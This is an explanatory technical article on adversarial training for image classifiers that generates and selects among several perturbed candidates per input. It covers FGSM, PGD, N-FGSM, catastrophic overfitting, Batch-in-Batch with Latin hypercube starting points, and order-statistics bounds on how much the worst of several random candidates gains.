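# Adversarial training with several perturbed candidates per input: generating them, selecting among them, and what it costs

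## Adversarial training with one candidate and with several

Adversarial training makes machine-learning models, mostly image classifiers, harder to fool. An ordinary classifier can label a photograph correctly and then mislabel a copy whose pixels differ by amounts too small for a person to notice. Researchers call such a copy an adversarial example. At every step of adversarial training, an attack algorithm changes the training images to raise the model's error, and the model then learns from the changed images with their correct labels.

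The standard procedure generates one perturbed version of each image per training step. A smaller group of methods generates several different perturbed versions, called candidates, and then selects which of them to train on. The extra candidates take more computation, so they are worth generating only if the trained model resists attacks better than one trained with a single candidate per image.

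### The min-max problem

Most work in the field uses a formulation from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Training looks for the model weights θ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

Here x is an input, y its correct label, and D the distribution that the data come from. L is the loss, usually cross-entropy, which grows as the model assigns less probability to the correct label. The perturbation δ must belong to an allowed set S. For images, S usually contains every δ that changes no pixel value by more than ε, the perturbation budget. A common budget is 8/255, or eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale used in image files.

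In the inner maximisation, the attacker holds the weights fixed and looks for the allowed perturbation δ that raises the loss most. The trainer then handles the outer minimisation with an ordinary gradient update at x + δ instead of x. If the inner search were exact, a small training loss would guarantee that no allowed perturbation could produce a large loss. Exact search is infeasible because the loss of a neural network has many local maxima in δ, so every practical method uses an approximate attack. Generating several candidates is one way to improve the approximation.

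### Three attacks

The oldest of the usual attacks, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. The sign function keeps the direction and discards the size, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the full budget. If the loss were linear in the input, this would solve the inner problem exactly, because each pixel would add its own term to the loss and each term would be largest at one end of the allowed range. In practice the loss is nonlinear, so the single step can produce a loss well below the maximum.

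Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes k smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. From a starting point δ⁰, often random within the budget, it repeats

$$\delta^{t+1} = \Pi\Big[\delta^{t} + \alpha\cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta} L(\theta,x+\delta^{t},y)\big)\Big],\qquad t=0,\dots,k-1.$$

The step size α is smaller than the budget, for example ε/4. The projection Π clips every entry of δ to the range from −ε to ε. PGD-10 computes ten gradients for the attack and one more for the weight update, while ordinary training computes only the gradient for the weight update.

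N-FGSM, which de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Make Some Noise*, keeps the single step but adds strong noise first:

$$\delta = \eta + \alpha\cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x} L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big),\qquad \eta\sim \mathrm{Uniform}[-2\varepsilon,\,2\varepsilon]^d.$$

Here d is the number of pixel values, and α equals ε by default. The final perturbation is not clipped, so a pixel can move by as much as 3ε, which is 24/255 when ε is 8/255. A training candidate may lie well outside the region used for test attacks. De Jorge and colleagues justify this by treating the noise as data augmentation and centring the attack on the noisy image. When they instead clipped the perturbation around the clean image, they lost part of the gradient step, the perturbations came closer to plain noise, and the trained models were less robust.

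### How researchers measure robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after a named attack perturbs them within the budget. The choice of attack matters because a weak one misses errors and makes the model look more robust than it is.

PGD is the usual test, but its fixed step size and its use of cross-entropy can make it miss adversarial examples. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) built AutoAttack to reduce reliance on a single hand-tuned attack. It combines two self-adjusting versions of PGD with different loss functions; FAB, which uses gradients to search for the smallest change that flips the label; and Square Attack, which queries the model without using gradients. An input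 counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. On more than 50 published models, AutoAttack almost always found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models the reduction exceeded 10%. Croce and Hein offer it as a minimum test for new defences and do not claim that it finds every weakness.

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients give an attack no useful direction, so the attack fails even though successful perturbations exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR conference. Seven relied on a form of gradient masking, and new attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh in part. Adversarial training with PGD was one of the two that did not rely on it. The paper also lists warning signs of gradient masking, including random sampling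 within the budget finding errors that gradient-based attacks missed.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training takes little compute, but for years it had a reputation for not working. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, identified the failure behind much of this reputation and named it catastrophic overfitting. Robust accuracy against PGD drops to about zero within a few epochs (passes through the training data), while the model stays robust to the single-step attack used in training.

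Their experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, and a perturbation budget of 8/255. FGSM training that started each attack from the clean image gave 85.18% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy against a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts. Starting from a uniformly random point within the budget gave 85.32% clean accuracy and 44.01% robust accuracy. Robust accuracy fell to 0.00% again when the step size was twice the budget, even with the random start.

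Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked the collapse in much finer detail by saving the weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy against PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Meanwhile, the cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD-10's fell from 0.82 to 0.00. The single training step no longer pointed towards higher loss. Other weak attacks also failed. After the collapse, the model's accuracy was as high as 86% against a three-step PGD attack, even though PGD-10 defeated it.

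*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) had described how this can happen. The weights that training adjusts also determine the gradient that the attack uses, so training can reach a low loss in two ways. The model can become robust, or its loss surface can become so sharply curved around the training inputs that one gradient step produces a harmless perturbation. The single-step training loss does not penalise the second outcome, called gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues added a small random step before computing the gradient to escape the curved region, and found that this made the attack stronger. Wong and colleagues later drew the random start from the whole perturbation budget and used the full step size, and single-step training became competitive with PGD.

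The random start only partly solved the problem. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that it delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70. When de Jorge and colleagues reran the method with its recommended settings, it failed on CIFAR-10 at the same budget of 8/255. N-FGSM uses stronger, unclipped noise and avoided the collapse in their experiments, including at larger budgets.

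Researchers still disagree about why random starts help. The answer matters for methods that make several candidates, since these often promise more diverse training examples. Wong and colleagues suspected that FGSM from the clean image lacks diversity, because it changes each pixel only by −ε, 0 or ε, so the model may become robust at those values only. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested this idea by running PGD training with every perturbation forced to the corners of the allowed region. The model reached 50.64% robust accuracy, against 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, and they concluded that diversity was not the crucial factor. They think a random start helps because it shortens the average perturbation, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a short distance. N-FGSM does not fit this explanation well, since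 its perturbations are longer on average and it still avoids the collapse.

More recent work explains the collapse differently. Pan attributes it to the weights drifting in directions that barely change the training loss, and *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) treats it as overfitting to a trigger, as in a backdoor attack. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a few training examples already have a lower loss after the attack than before it, while the model still shows no sign of collapse. Whichever explanation is right, an attacked candidate can therefore be easier for the model than its own starting point, and a method that generates only one candidate has nothing to compare it with.

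### Where the idea of several candidates came from

Attackers were the first to use several candidates routinely. They run PGD from several random starting points and count the attack as successful if any run fools the model. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This is a good reason to train on a single PGD candidate, because a second run would probably end at about the same loss. The reason is weaker for single-step attacks, whose result depends heavily on the gradient at the starting point.

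Training on the worst of several candidates began with small rotations and shifts, for which gradient-based attacks work badly. To make classifiers tolerate these changes, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, sampled ten random transformations of each image and trained on the one with the highest loss. Gong, Ren and colleagues (2020) extended the procedure in *MaxUp* to any random augmentation, mainly to raise clean accuracy.

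Copying batches comes from work on data augmentation, which means training on randomly cropped, flipped or otherwise altered images. Hoffer, Ben-Nun and colleagues (2019), in *Augment your batch*, placed several differently augmented copies of each image in the same batch and averaged their gradients. *MultiGrain* (2019) introduced a similar scheme. *Drawing Multiple Augmentation Samples Per Image During Training Efficiently Decreases Test Error* (2021) found that large numbers of copies kept improving generalisation when they shared a batch, but that performance began to degrade when neighbouring batches held one copy each.

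### The four stages

Wu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Batch-in-Batch*, combined these ideas in a framework for adversarial training. Each training step has four stages:

1. Copy the batch of n inputs m times, which gives m · n inputs.
2. Choose a starting perturbation for every copy. The m starting points for one input can be independent random draws, or the method can choose them jointly so that they spread out.
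3. Run the attack, such as N-FGSM or PGD, on every copy. The result is a table of candidates with n rows and m columns, in which row i holds all the candidates for input i.
4. Select the candidates that enter the weight update, using the current model's predictions on them.

Write xᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ for the j-th candidate of input i, K for the set of pairs (i, j) that the selection rule keeps, and λ for the learning rate. With plain gradient descent, the weight update is then

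$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\lambda}{|K|}\sum_{(i,j)\in K}\nabla_\theta L\big(\theta,\,x_i^{(j)},\,y_i\big).$$

Single-candidate training is the case m = 1 in which K contains every input. The table then has one column, so the procedure reduces to ordinary N-FGSM or PGD training. Older methods that skip the attack stage also fit the scheme. MaxUp keeps the highest-loss copy in each row, while Hoffer and colleagues keep the whole table.

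In the min-max problem, keeping the highest-loss candidate for each input replaces the maximum over all allowed perturbations with a maximum over m of them. If every candidate stays within the budget, this value cannot exceed the true maximum, and adding a candidate to the same set can only raise it or leave it unchanged. The upper bound may not hold for N-FGSM's unclipped candidates, because the loss at a point outside the budget can be larger than any loss within it.

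### Choosing versions and choosing inputs

Selection can mean choosing which version of an input to train on, or choosing which inputs to attack or include in the update. Gong and colleagues distinguish these by comparing MaxUp with online hard example mining, which trains on the hardest inputs in a batch. MaxUp takes a maximum over altered copies of one image, so every image still contributes once, whereas hard example mining takes a maximum over unrelated images and so gives difficult cases more weight in training.

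Suppose a batch has 128 images and m is 4. A rule for choosing among versions generates 512 candidates and keeps 128, one per image. A rule for choosing among inputs might attack only 50 of the 128 images, with one candidate for each. The first rule takes more computation than generating one candidate for every image, and the second takes less.

Some selection rules both add candidates and change how much each image counts in training. One rule in Batch-in-Batch keeps only the candidates that the current model misclassifies. With four candidates per image, an image counts once for each misclassified candidate, and is left out of the update if there are none. If a model trained this way beats ordinary single-candidate training, the gain may come from the additional candidates or from the reweighting of the images. Separating the two effects requires another run that applies the same rule with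 one candidate per image (m = 1).

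## How the candidates are made different from one another

Attacking m copies of an image can help only if the attacks end at different perturbations. If they all end at the same one, the selection rule has m identical candidates to choose from, and averaging their gradients gives the same result as using one of them. FGSM and PGD have no randomness after the starting point, so the usual way to get different perturbations is to start each copy from a different point.

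Candidates that start at different points can still end at the same one. If the loss were linear around an image, the gradient would be the same everywhere, and every candidate would move in the same direction. PGD-10 with a step of ε/4 can travel 2.5ε in total, which is more than the full width of the allowed range (2ε), so clipping would leave every candidate in the same corner. N-FGSM does not clip, so its candidates would stay exactly as far apart as they started.

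Real losses are curved, and PGD runs end in different places. Mądry and colleagues found that the end points were about as far apart as two random points in the allowed region, at angles close to 90°. Since the final losses cluster tightly, candidates can differ in almost every pixel and still be about equally hard for the model. *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020) describes a method that learns a distribution of perturbations for each image and trains on samples from it. These samples were farther apart than PGD examples, with an average Euclidean distance of 1.95 against 1.56, but had similar attack power. The paper still attributes a smoother loss surface around the clean images to the wider spread.

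If candidates differ only in ways that do not change the loss, the differences do not help a method that keeps only the highest-loss candidate. They may still help a method that trains on every candidate, because two candidates with the same loss can give different weight gradients.

### Independent random starts

The simplest method adds a separate random offset to every pixel value of every copy, drawn uniformly between −ε and ε, or between −2ε and 2ε for N-FGSM. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), and with so many values, independently drawn copies are almost never close together. The squared difference between two uniform draws from a range of width 2ε averages (2ε)²/6. For pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 8/255, summing this over all 3,072 values and taking the square root gives a distance of about 1.42. The distance between most pairs is within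 one or two per cent of this figure.

Independent random starts are well separated in pixels, but the model gives nearly the same predictions for them. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, measured the distance between the logits (the raw scores, one per class) that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier gave at different starting points. The mean distance was 0.38 for uniform random starts and only 0.43 after two PGD steps. It reached 6.41 for starts that they chose specifically to change the output.

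### Latin hypercube sampling in Batch-in-Batch

Wu and colleagues choose the m starting points jointly, using a modified form of Latin hypercube sampling, an older technique for spreading a few samples evenly over many dimensions. The procedure has five steps:

1. For each pixel value, cut the interval from 0 to 1 into m slices of equal width.
2. Shuffle the slices and give each copy a different one, with a new shuffle for every pixel value.
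3. Add jitter, a random number between 0 and 1/m, so that each copy lands at a random position inside its slice.
4. Rescale the result u to the perturbation range with the formula 2εu − ε. For N-FGSM, 2ε takes the place of ε.
5. Use the same m offsets for every image in the batch, so that copy 1 of every image receives offset 1, copy 2 receives offset 2, and so on.

Take m = 3, an image with only two pixels, and a budget of 8 brightness steps. Each pixel's range runs from −8 to 8, and the slices meet at −2.67 and 2.67. One possible draw is:

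| Copy | Slice start, pixel 1 | Slice start, pixel 2 | Jitter (pixel 1, pixel 2) | Starting offset (pixel 1, pixel 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 0.10, 0.25 | 4.27, −4.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.20, 0.05 | −4.80, −1.87 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.15, 0.30 | −0.27, 7.47 |

For copy 1, the first pixel has u = 2/3 + 0.10 = 0.767, and 16 × 0.767 − 8 = 4.27. In each pixel, one copy starts in the low slice, one in the middle slice and one in the high slice. Independent draws could have put all three copies in the same slice.

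The method guarantees this spread only for each pixel value on its own. If the two shuffles had agreed, all three copies would lie along a diagonal, leaving large parts of the square empty. With 3,072 separate shuffles, such coincidences average out.

Reusing the offsets in step 5 reduces the amount of sampling, so a batch of 128 images with m = 4 needs four offset vectors instead of 512. Wu and colleagues compare this with the random start of Tramèr and colleagues, which allows only two values per pixel throughout training. They argue that their method avoids this drawback because they keep redrawing the offsets. According to their text, they redraw them at the start of each epoch, but in their pseudocode they do so for every batch.

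### How much joint sampling can add

A short calculation shows how much farther apart Latin hypercube sampling puts the starts. Let a and b be the slice numbers of two copies in one pixel value, from 0 to m − 1, and let s and t be their positions inside the slices, from 0 to 1. The offsets then differ by 2ε(a − b + s − t)/m. Since a and b are never equal, the mean of (a − b)² is m(m + 1)/6. The mean of (s − t)² is 1/6, and the cross term averages to zero. The mean squared difference is therefore

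$$\frac{4\varepsilon^2}{m^2}\left[\frac{m(m+1)}{6}+\frac{1}{6}\right]=\frac{4\varepsilon^2}{6}\left[1+\frac{m+1}{m^2}\right].$$

Independent draws give a mean squared difference of 4ε²/6 per coordinate, so joint sampling multiplies the mean squared distance by 1 + (m + 1)/m². The distance grows by the square root of this factor, which is an increase of about 32% at m = 2, 20% at m = 3, 15% at m = 4 and 5% at m = 10. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and m = 3, the typical distance rises from 1.42 to 1.71. The advantage shrinks as m grows, although the method is meant to benefit from a larger m.

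If each start must remain uniform over the range, no design can do much better than Latin hypercube sampling. The squared length of the sum of the m offset vectors cannot be negative, so the mean squared distance between starts can be at most 1 + 1/(m − 1) times that of independent draws. At m = 3 the limit is 1.50, and Latin hypercube sampling reaches 1.44. The gain is small because independent draws in thousands of dimensions are already far apart.

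Wu and colleagues generated three starting points with each method, recorded the smallest distance between any two, and repeated this with 1,000 random seeds at ε = 8/255. The Latin hypercube starts were farther apart. The difference grew with ε because the rescaling makes both distances proportional to ε, so the relative advantage stays the same.

Wu and colleagues also checked whether the candidates still differ after the attack. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they computed the standard deviation of the losses of four adversarial examples, then averaged it over the images. Across four models, attacks from Latin hypercube starts gave a higher standard deviation than attacks from uniform starts. The researchers take this as a sign that the attack is more likely to come close to the highest possible loss. The evidence is indirect, because the standard deviation also rises when some candidates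 become weaker. The highest of the four losses would have been a more direct measure.

In the same experiment, losses varied less on models trained with Batch-in-Batch than on the baselines, and the choice of starting point made less difference to the single-step attack. Wu and colleagues attribute this to a smoother loss surface. If they are right, successful training gradually removes the differences that joint sampling is meant to use.

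Their ablation trained PreActResNet18, a medium-sized image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with and without the joint sampling, using a perturbation budget of 16/255. The selection rule kept only misclassified candidates, and they measured robust accuracy with a 50-step PGD attack.

| Training attack | Starting points | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Time per step (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
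| N-FGSM | Uniform | 60.25 | 28.91 | 0.152 |
| N-FGSM | Latin hypercube | 60.70 | 29.14 | 0.160 |
| PGD-10 | Uniform | 60.45 | 32.52 | 0.643 |
| PGD-10 | Latin hypercube | 62.32 | 33.36 | 0.651 |

Replacing uniform starts with Latin hypercube starts in Batch-in-Batch raised robust accuracy by 0.23 percentage points with N-FGSM and 0.84 with PGD-10, while each step took about 5% and 1% longer, respectively. Wu and colleagues call the boost minor. Both gains could be chance, since the two models with Latin hypercube starts had standard deviations of 0.88 and 0.84 points over three random seeds. Ordinary N-FGSM training reached 26.16% in the same setting, and Batch-in-Batch beat it by 2.75 points with uniform starts and 2.98 with Latin hypercube starts.

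The gain was larger with PGD-10, although Wu and colleagues conclude that careful initialisation improves diversity especially for single-step attacks. The linear argument also suggests that PGD should preserve less of the difference between starts. With so few seeds, the order of the two gains may be due to chance. The comparison may also mix two changes, because all images in a batch share the Latin hypercube starts, while ordinary N-FGSM draws a new start for each image.

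### Keeping the copies apart during the attack

Another approach is to separate the copies throughout the attack. *Adversarial Training via Adaptive Knowledge Amalgamation of an Ensemble of Teachers* (2024) does this with Stein variational gradient descent, which updates all the copies jointly. Each update moves the copies towards stronger attacks, using a weighted sum of the gradients at all of them, with weights set by a kernel function. It also pushes the copies away from each other so that they do not collapse into one.

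The kernel's width controls the balance between repulsion and gradient descent. As the width grows towards infinity, the repulsion disappears and the update approaches ordinary gradient descent. Repulsion helps when well-separated starts would all lead to the same corner, which Latin hypercube sampling cannot prevent. Unlike Batch-in-Batch, the paper gives n adversarial versions of an image to n teacher models and the clean image to the student model.

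### Several points along one attack direction

Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, vary only the length of the perturbation. They compute one FGSM perturbation δ from a random start and place c candidates at equal intervals along it:

$$x+\tfrac{1}{c}\delta,\quad x+\tfrac{2}{c}\delta,\quad \dots,\quad x+\delta.$$

With c = 4, the candidates lie at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the full perturbation. If the loss were linear, the last would always be the hardest and the others would be redundant. The shorter candidates matter when the loss rises and then falls along the direction of the perturbation.

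Kim and colleagues found that after catastrophic overfitting, a model could classify an image correctly at the full perturbation but misclassify it partway there. They tested 100 points along the attack direction for each image. The share of images with such errors rose when robust accuracy against PGD fell, and robust accuracy recovered when they disappeared for some epochs. Training had used only full-length perturbations, so it did not correct errors at shorter ones.

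Kim and colleagues' method trains on the shortest candidate that the model misclassifies, so the perturbation length differs from image to image. The length is close to zero for most images early in training and grows as the model improves. To test whether this gradual growth explained the benefit, they applied the average length from each epoch to every image in ordinary single-step training, but that model still collapsed. Gradual growth was therefore not enough without adjusting the length for each image.

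The candidates take little extra compute because they share one gradient. If a forward pass and a backward pass through the network each count as one unit, ordinary single-step training takes 4 units, two for the attack and two for the weight update. Each candidate adds one forward pass, so training with c candidates takes c + 4 units. Training with PGD-2 takes 6.

After 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, ordinary single-step training had collapsed to 0.1% robust accuracy against a 50-step PGD attack. Kim and colleagues' method, which takes its candidates from a single line, avoided the collapse and reached 32.5% with two candidates, 33.9% with three and 33.7% with four. The standard deviations for three and four candidates were above 2 points, so the experiment gives no clear evidence that more than two help. PGD-7 training, which searches in several directions, did better, at 40.5%.

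### Random directions in the model's output

Since distant starting points can give nearly identical outputs, one can choose the starts by their effect on the output instead. Tashiro and colleagues do this for attacks. They draw a vector w with one random entry between −1 and 1 for each class, and then change the image so that the logits f(x) move in the direction of w:

$$x^{k+1}=\Pi\big[x^{k}+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, w^{\top}f(x^{k})\big)\big].$$

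Π is the projection from PGD. A vector with a large entry for "cat" and a negative one for "ship" gives a starting point with a higher cat score and a lower ship score. Another vector raises the scores of other classes. Two such steps were enough to produce the output distance of 6.41, and the ordinary attack starts from the resulting point.

The new starts made PGD stronger with the same amount of computation. Tashiro and colleagues ran 20 restarts per image and removed two steps from each attack to offset the two initial ones. Accuracy under attack fell from 46.06% to 44.45% on a robust CIFAR-10 model and from 43.5% to 42.3% on an ImageNet model. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it hardly changed (90.31% to 90.21%). They suspect that the method helps more when the model is more nonlinear, because pixel differences then predict output differences less well.

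Wang, Xu and Wang (2020) applied a similar idea to training in *Initializing Perturbations in Multiple Directions for Fast Adversarial Training*, which introduces a method called DIP-FAT. Before the FGSM step, they look for a starting perturbation that moves the model's output far in a random direction. They report that this reduces overfitting to FGSM examples and improves clean accuracy.

DIP-FAT makes one perturbation per image in each training step, despite the "multiple directions" in its title. The directions vary from step to step, so it is single-candidate training with a more varied start. Drawing m directions for each image would give m candidates, but would take more computation than Latin hypercube sampling. Each N-FGSM copy would need three attack gradients instead of one if it used Tashiro and colleagues' two initial steps.

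### Random changes to the adversarial output

Worzyk and Yu, in *Broad Adversarial Training with Data Augmentation in the Output Space*, avoid making more images altogether. They run one PGD attack to obtain an adversarial image x′, compute its logits, and add random noise to the logits:

$$z_s=f(x')+\alpha_s\,\xi_s\,\big(f(x')-f(x)\big),\qquad \xi_s\sim N(0,1).$$

The noise is larger for classes whose score the attack changed more, and α sets its overall scale. Worzyk and Yu make ten noisy outputs per image, average their losses and add the result to the usual adversarial loss. In their preliminary runs, more than about ten added too much noise, and too few had no effect.

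They first checked whether the noisy outputs still represented the same kind of error. All of them kept the attack's wrong class when there was little noise, but as the noise increased, a growing share moved to a third class that was neither the true class nor the attack's. They therefore reduced the noise during training, although the best starting scale for supervised training, 2.5, was surprisingly large.

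Unlike the candidates in Batch-in-Batch, these ten pseudo-candidates are noisy outputs from a single forward pass at x′, and nobody has shown that each could be produced by an allowed image. If training treats the noise as a constant, they change only how strongly the loss pushes each class score, and give no information about how the network behaves at other points near the image.

Worzyk and Yu trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and averaged five runs. Robust accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack rose from 52.49% to 53.05% at the same budget and from 22.21% to 26.78% at twice the budget, but clean accuracy fell from 81.85% to 76.60%. When they added one million synthetic training images, clean accuracy barely changed (84.15% against 84.20%), and robust accuracy rose by 0.58 points at 8/255 and 0.79 at 16/255. They think the method overfits to the training perturbations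 when the dataset is small.

### Whether enlarged batches weaken the candidates

All the copies usually go through the attack in one enlarged batch. Redgrave and Crum, in *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness*, found that larger batches can weaken attacks. They attacked four standard ImageNet classifiers with batches of 1 to 128 images. In the most extreme case, a PGD attack that limited the perturbation's Euclidean length fooled the InceptionV3 model on 94.54% of images in batches of 1 and 85.47% in batches of 128.

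They trace the effect to the loss function. Common software averages the loss over the batch by default, which divides each image's gradient by the batch size. When they summed the losses instead, attacks kept their strength at every batch size.

Dividing a gradient by 128 does not change its sign, so the division would not matter in exact arithmetic. The harm has to come from limited numerical precision. If an entry becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, the pixel no longer moves. Redgrave and Crum found that attacks were weaker at every batch size with 16-bit numbers, which supports this explanation because 16-bit numbers round small values to zero much sooner than 32-bit numbers do.

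The same mechanism could affect Batch-in-Batch. With 128 images and m = 4, an averaged loss divides each gradient by 512 instead of 128. But the effect is probably small in the usual setting. Redgrave and Crum found it much weaker when the budget limits each pixel separately, as in nearly all the experiments on several candidates. They also attacked ordinary classifiers, which often make very confident predictions with tiny gradients. Wu and colleagues found Batch-in-Batch models less confident than their baselines, which should keep the gradients larger.

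Redgrave and Crum ran no adversarial training, so they did not measure loss of robustness in a trained model. They warn that replacing the average with a sum during training could force changes to the step size and other settings. Their warning applies to the weight update, where the size of the gradient matters. A sign-based attack uses only the gradient's sign, so one can sum the loss when making the candidates and average it when updating the weights. This adds no computation and is most useful in 16-bit training.

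## How much stronger the worst of m candidates is than a single one

The highest loss among m candidates exceeds their average loss by an amount that depends on m and on how widely the losses vary. If the losses follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the expected excess is s times eₘ, the average value of the largest of m draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives a general formula, which for the maximum becomes

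$$e_m = m\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\phi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{m-1}\,dx,$$

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative probability. The value is 0.56 for two draws, 1.03 for four, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. It can never exceed √(2 ln m), a bound that Nobel (2023), in *Gaussian Extreme Values*, states for dependent draws as well as independent ones.

Because eₘ grows so slowly with m, the benefit of keeping the highest-loss candidate depends mostly on the spread s, which differs greatly between random noise, PGD and single-step attacks.

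### Random candidates without gradient steps

MaxUp makes its candidates by random sampling alone. Gong and colleagues add independent noise vectors z₁, …, zₘ to each image, or apply m random augmentations, and solve

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{1\le j\le m} L(\theta,\,x+z_j,\,y)\Big].$$

The weight update needs only the gradient at the worst copy, a consequence of Danskin's theorem. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value, their main theorem gives the expected loss of the worst copy:

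$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_j L(x+z_j)\Big] = L(x) + \sigma\, e_m\,\lVert\nabla_x L(x)\rVert_2 + O(\sigma^2).$$

Gong and colleagues write the factor σeₘ as a constant that grows in proportion to σ√(log m). The proof has three steps:

1. For small noise, L(x + zⱼ) is approximately L(x) + g · zⱼ, where g is the gradient of the loss at x. The copies therefore differ only in g · zⱼ.
2. Gaussian noise has the same spread in every direction, so each g · zⱼ is a normal draw with mean zero and standard deviation σ‖g‖₂.
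3. The largest of m such draws is σeₘ‖g‖₂ on average.

Averaging the copies' losses removes this term because each g · zⱼ has mean zero, so first-order increases and decreases in the loss cancel in expectation. The expected average loss is L(x) plus terms of order σ² for any m. Extra copies make the estimate of the average less noisy but add no penalty on the gradient.

On a linear loss, a perturbation of length r along the gradient raises the loss by r‖g‖₂. Training on the worst of m noisy copies therefore penalises the model about as much as training on one gradient-aligned perturbation of length σeₘ. The noise itself is much longer, about σ√d for a vector with d entries, or 55.4σ for a CIFAR-10 image with its 3,072 values.

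| Number of random candidates (m) | Expected gain of the worst one, in units of σ‖g‖₂ | Share of the gain from a gradient step of the same length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.9% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.8% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 4.5% |
| 100 million | 5.7 | 10% |

The last row uses an approximation that holds for up to 100 million draws, from *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024). By Nobel's bound, matching the gradient step would take at least e¹⁵³⁶ (about 10⁶⁶⁷) candidates. One gradient takes about as much computation as evaluating two candidates, so random candidates cannot replace gradient steps on this scale.

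Choosing the noise vectors jointly hardly changes this. When the sums g · zⱼ are close to normal, the expected maximum grows in proportion to the typical distance between the vectors. The Latin hypercube starts in Batch-in-Batch would therefore raise the expected maximum by about 15% at m = 4, from 1.03 to 1.18.

The difficulty comes from the number of dimensions. Random search works much better when the attacker can vary only a few quantities, such as the rotation angle and two shifts in Engstrom and colleagues' experiments, because ten draws then cover a fair part of the possibilities.

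The theorem describes what happens as the noise approaches zero. The terms of order σ², which include the sum of the loss's second derivatives over all 3,072 values, may not be small at the noise levels researchers use. In the 2021 version of the paper, Gong and colleagues extend the result to any noise distribution with bounded variance. The worst copy still adds a penalty proportional to the size of the gradient, provided that m is at least 2 and the noise varies in every direction, as uniform noise does.

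### How many random copies a robustness guarantee needs

Earlier work on linear classifiers found the same gap between random and adversarial perturbations. According to *Robustness of classifiers* (2016), random noise must be about √d times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation before it changes the label. In a worked example with 2,500 dimensions in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), the ratio is 15 or more.

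Rajput, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Does Data Augmentation Lead to Positive Margin?*, studied how large a margin augmentation can guarantee. The margin of a classifier is the smallest distance from a training point to its decision boundary, and the guarantee must hold for every linear classifier that labels the original and added points correctly. Any positive guarantee takes at least d + 1 added points, which is 3,073 for CIFAR-10. That number is enough if one places the points using the best possible boundary, but in practice nobody knows that boundary in advance.

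For random noise of fixed length r, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ the guaranteed margin is no larger than

$$r\,\sqrt{\frac{2\ln M+2\ln(1/\delta)}{d}},$$

where M is the total number of noisy points. Apart from the δ term, this is Nobel's bound again, because noise of length r has a standard deviation of r/√d in any one direction. Ten noisy copies of each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, redrawn in each of 200 epochs, make 100 million points. With δ = 0.01, the guaranteed margin is then at most 12% of the noise length. A margin close to r would take a number of copies that grows exponentially with d.

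Much longer noise improves the result. Rajput and colleagues showed that about d² copies of each image guarantee a fixed fraction of the best possible margin if the noise length r exceeds that margin by a factor of up to roughly √(d/ln N), where N is the number of copies per image. For CIFAR-10, d² is 9.4 million and the factor is about 14. With still longer noise, copies from different classes mix, and no linear classifier can separate them.

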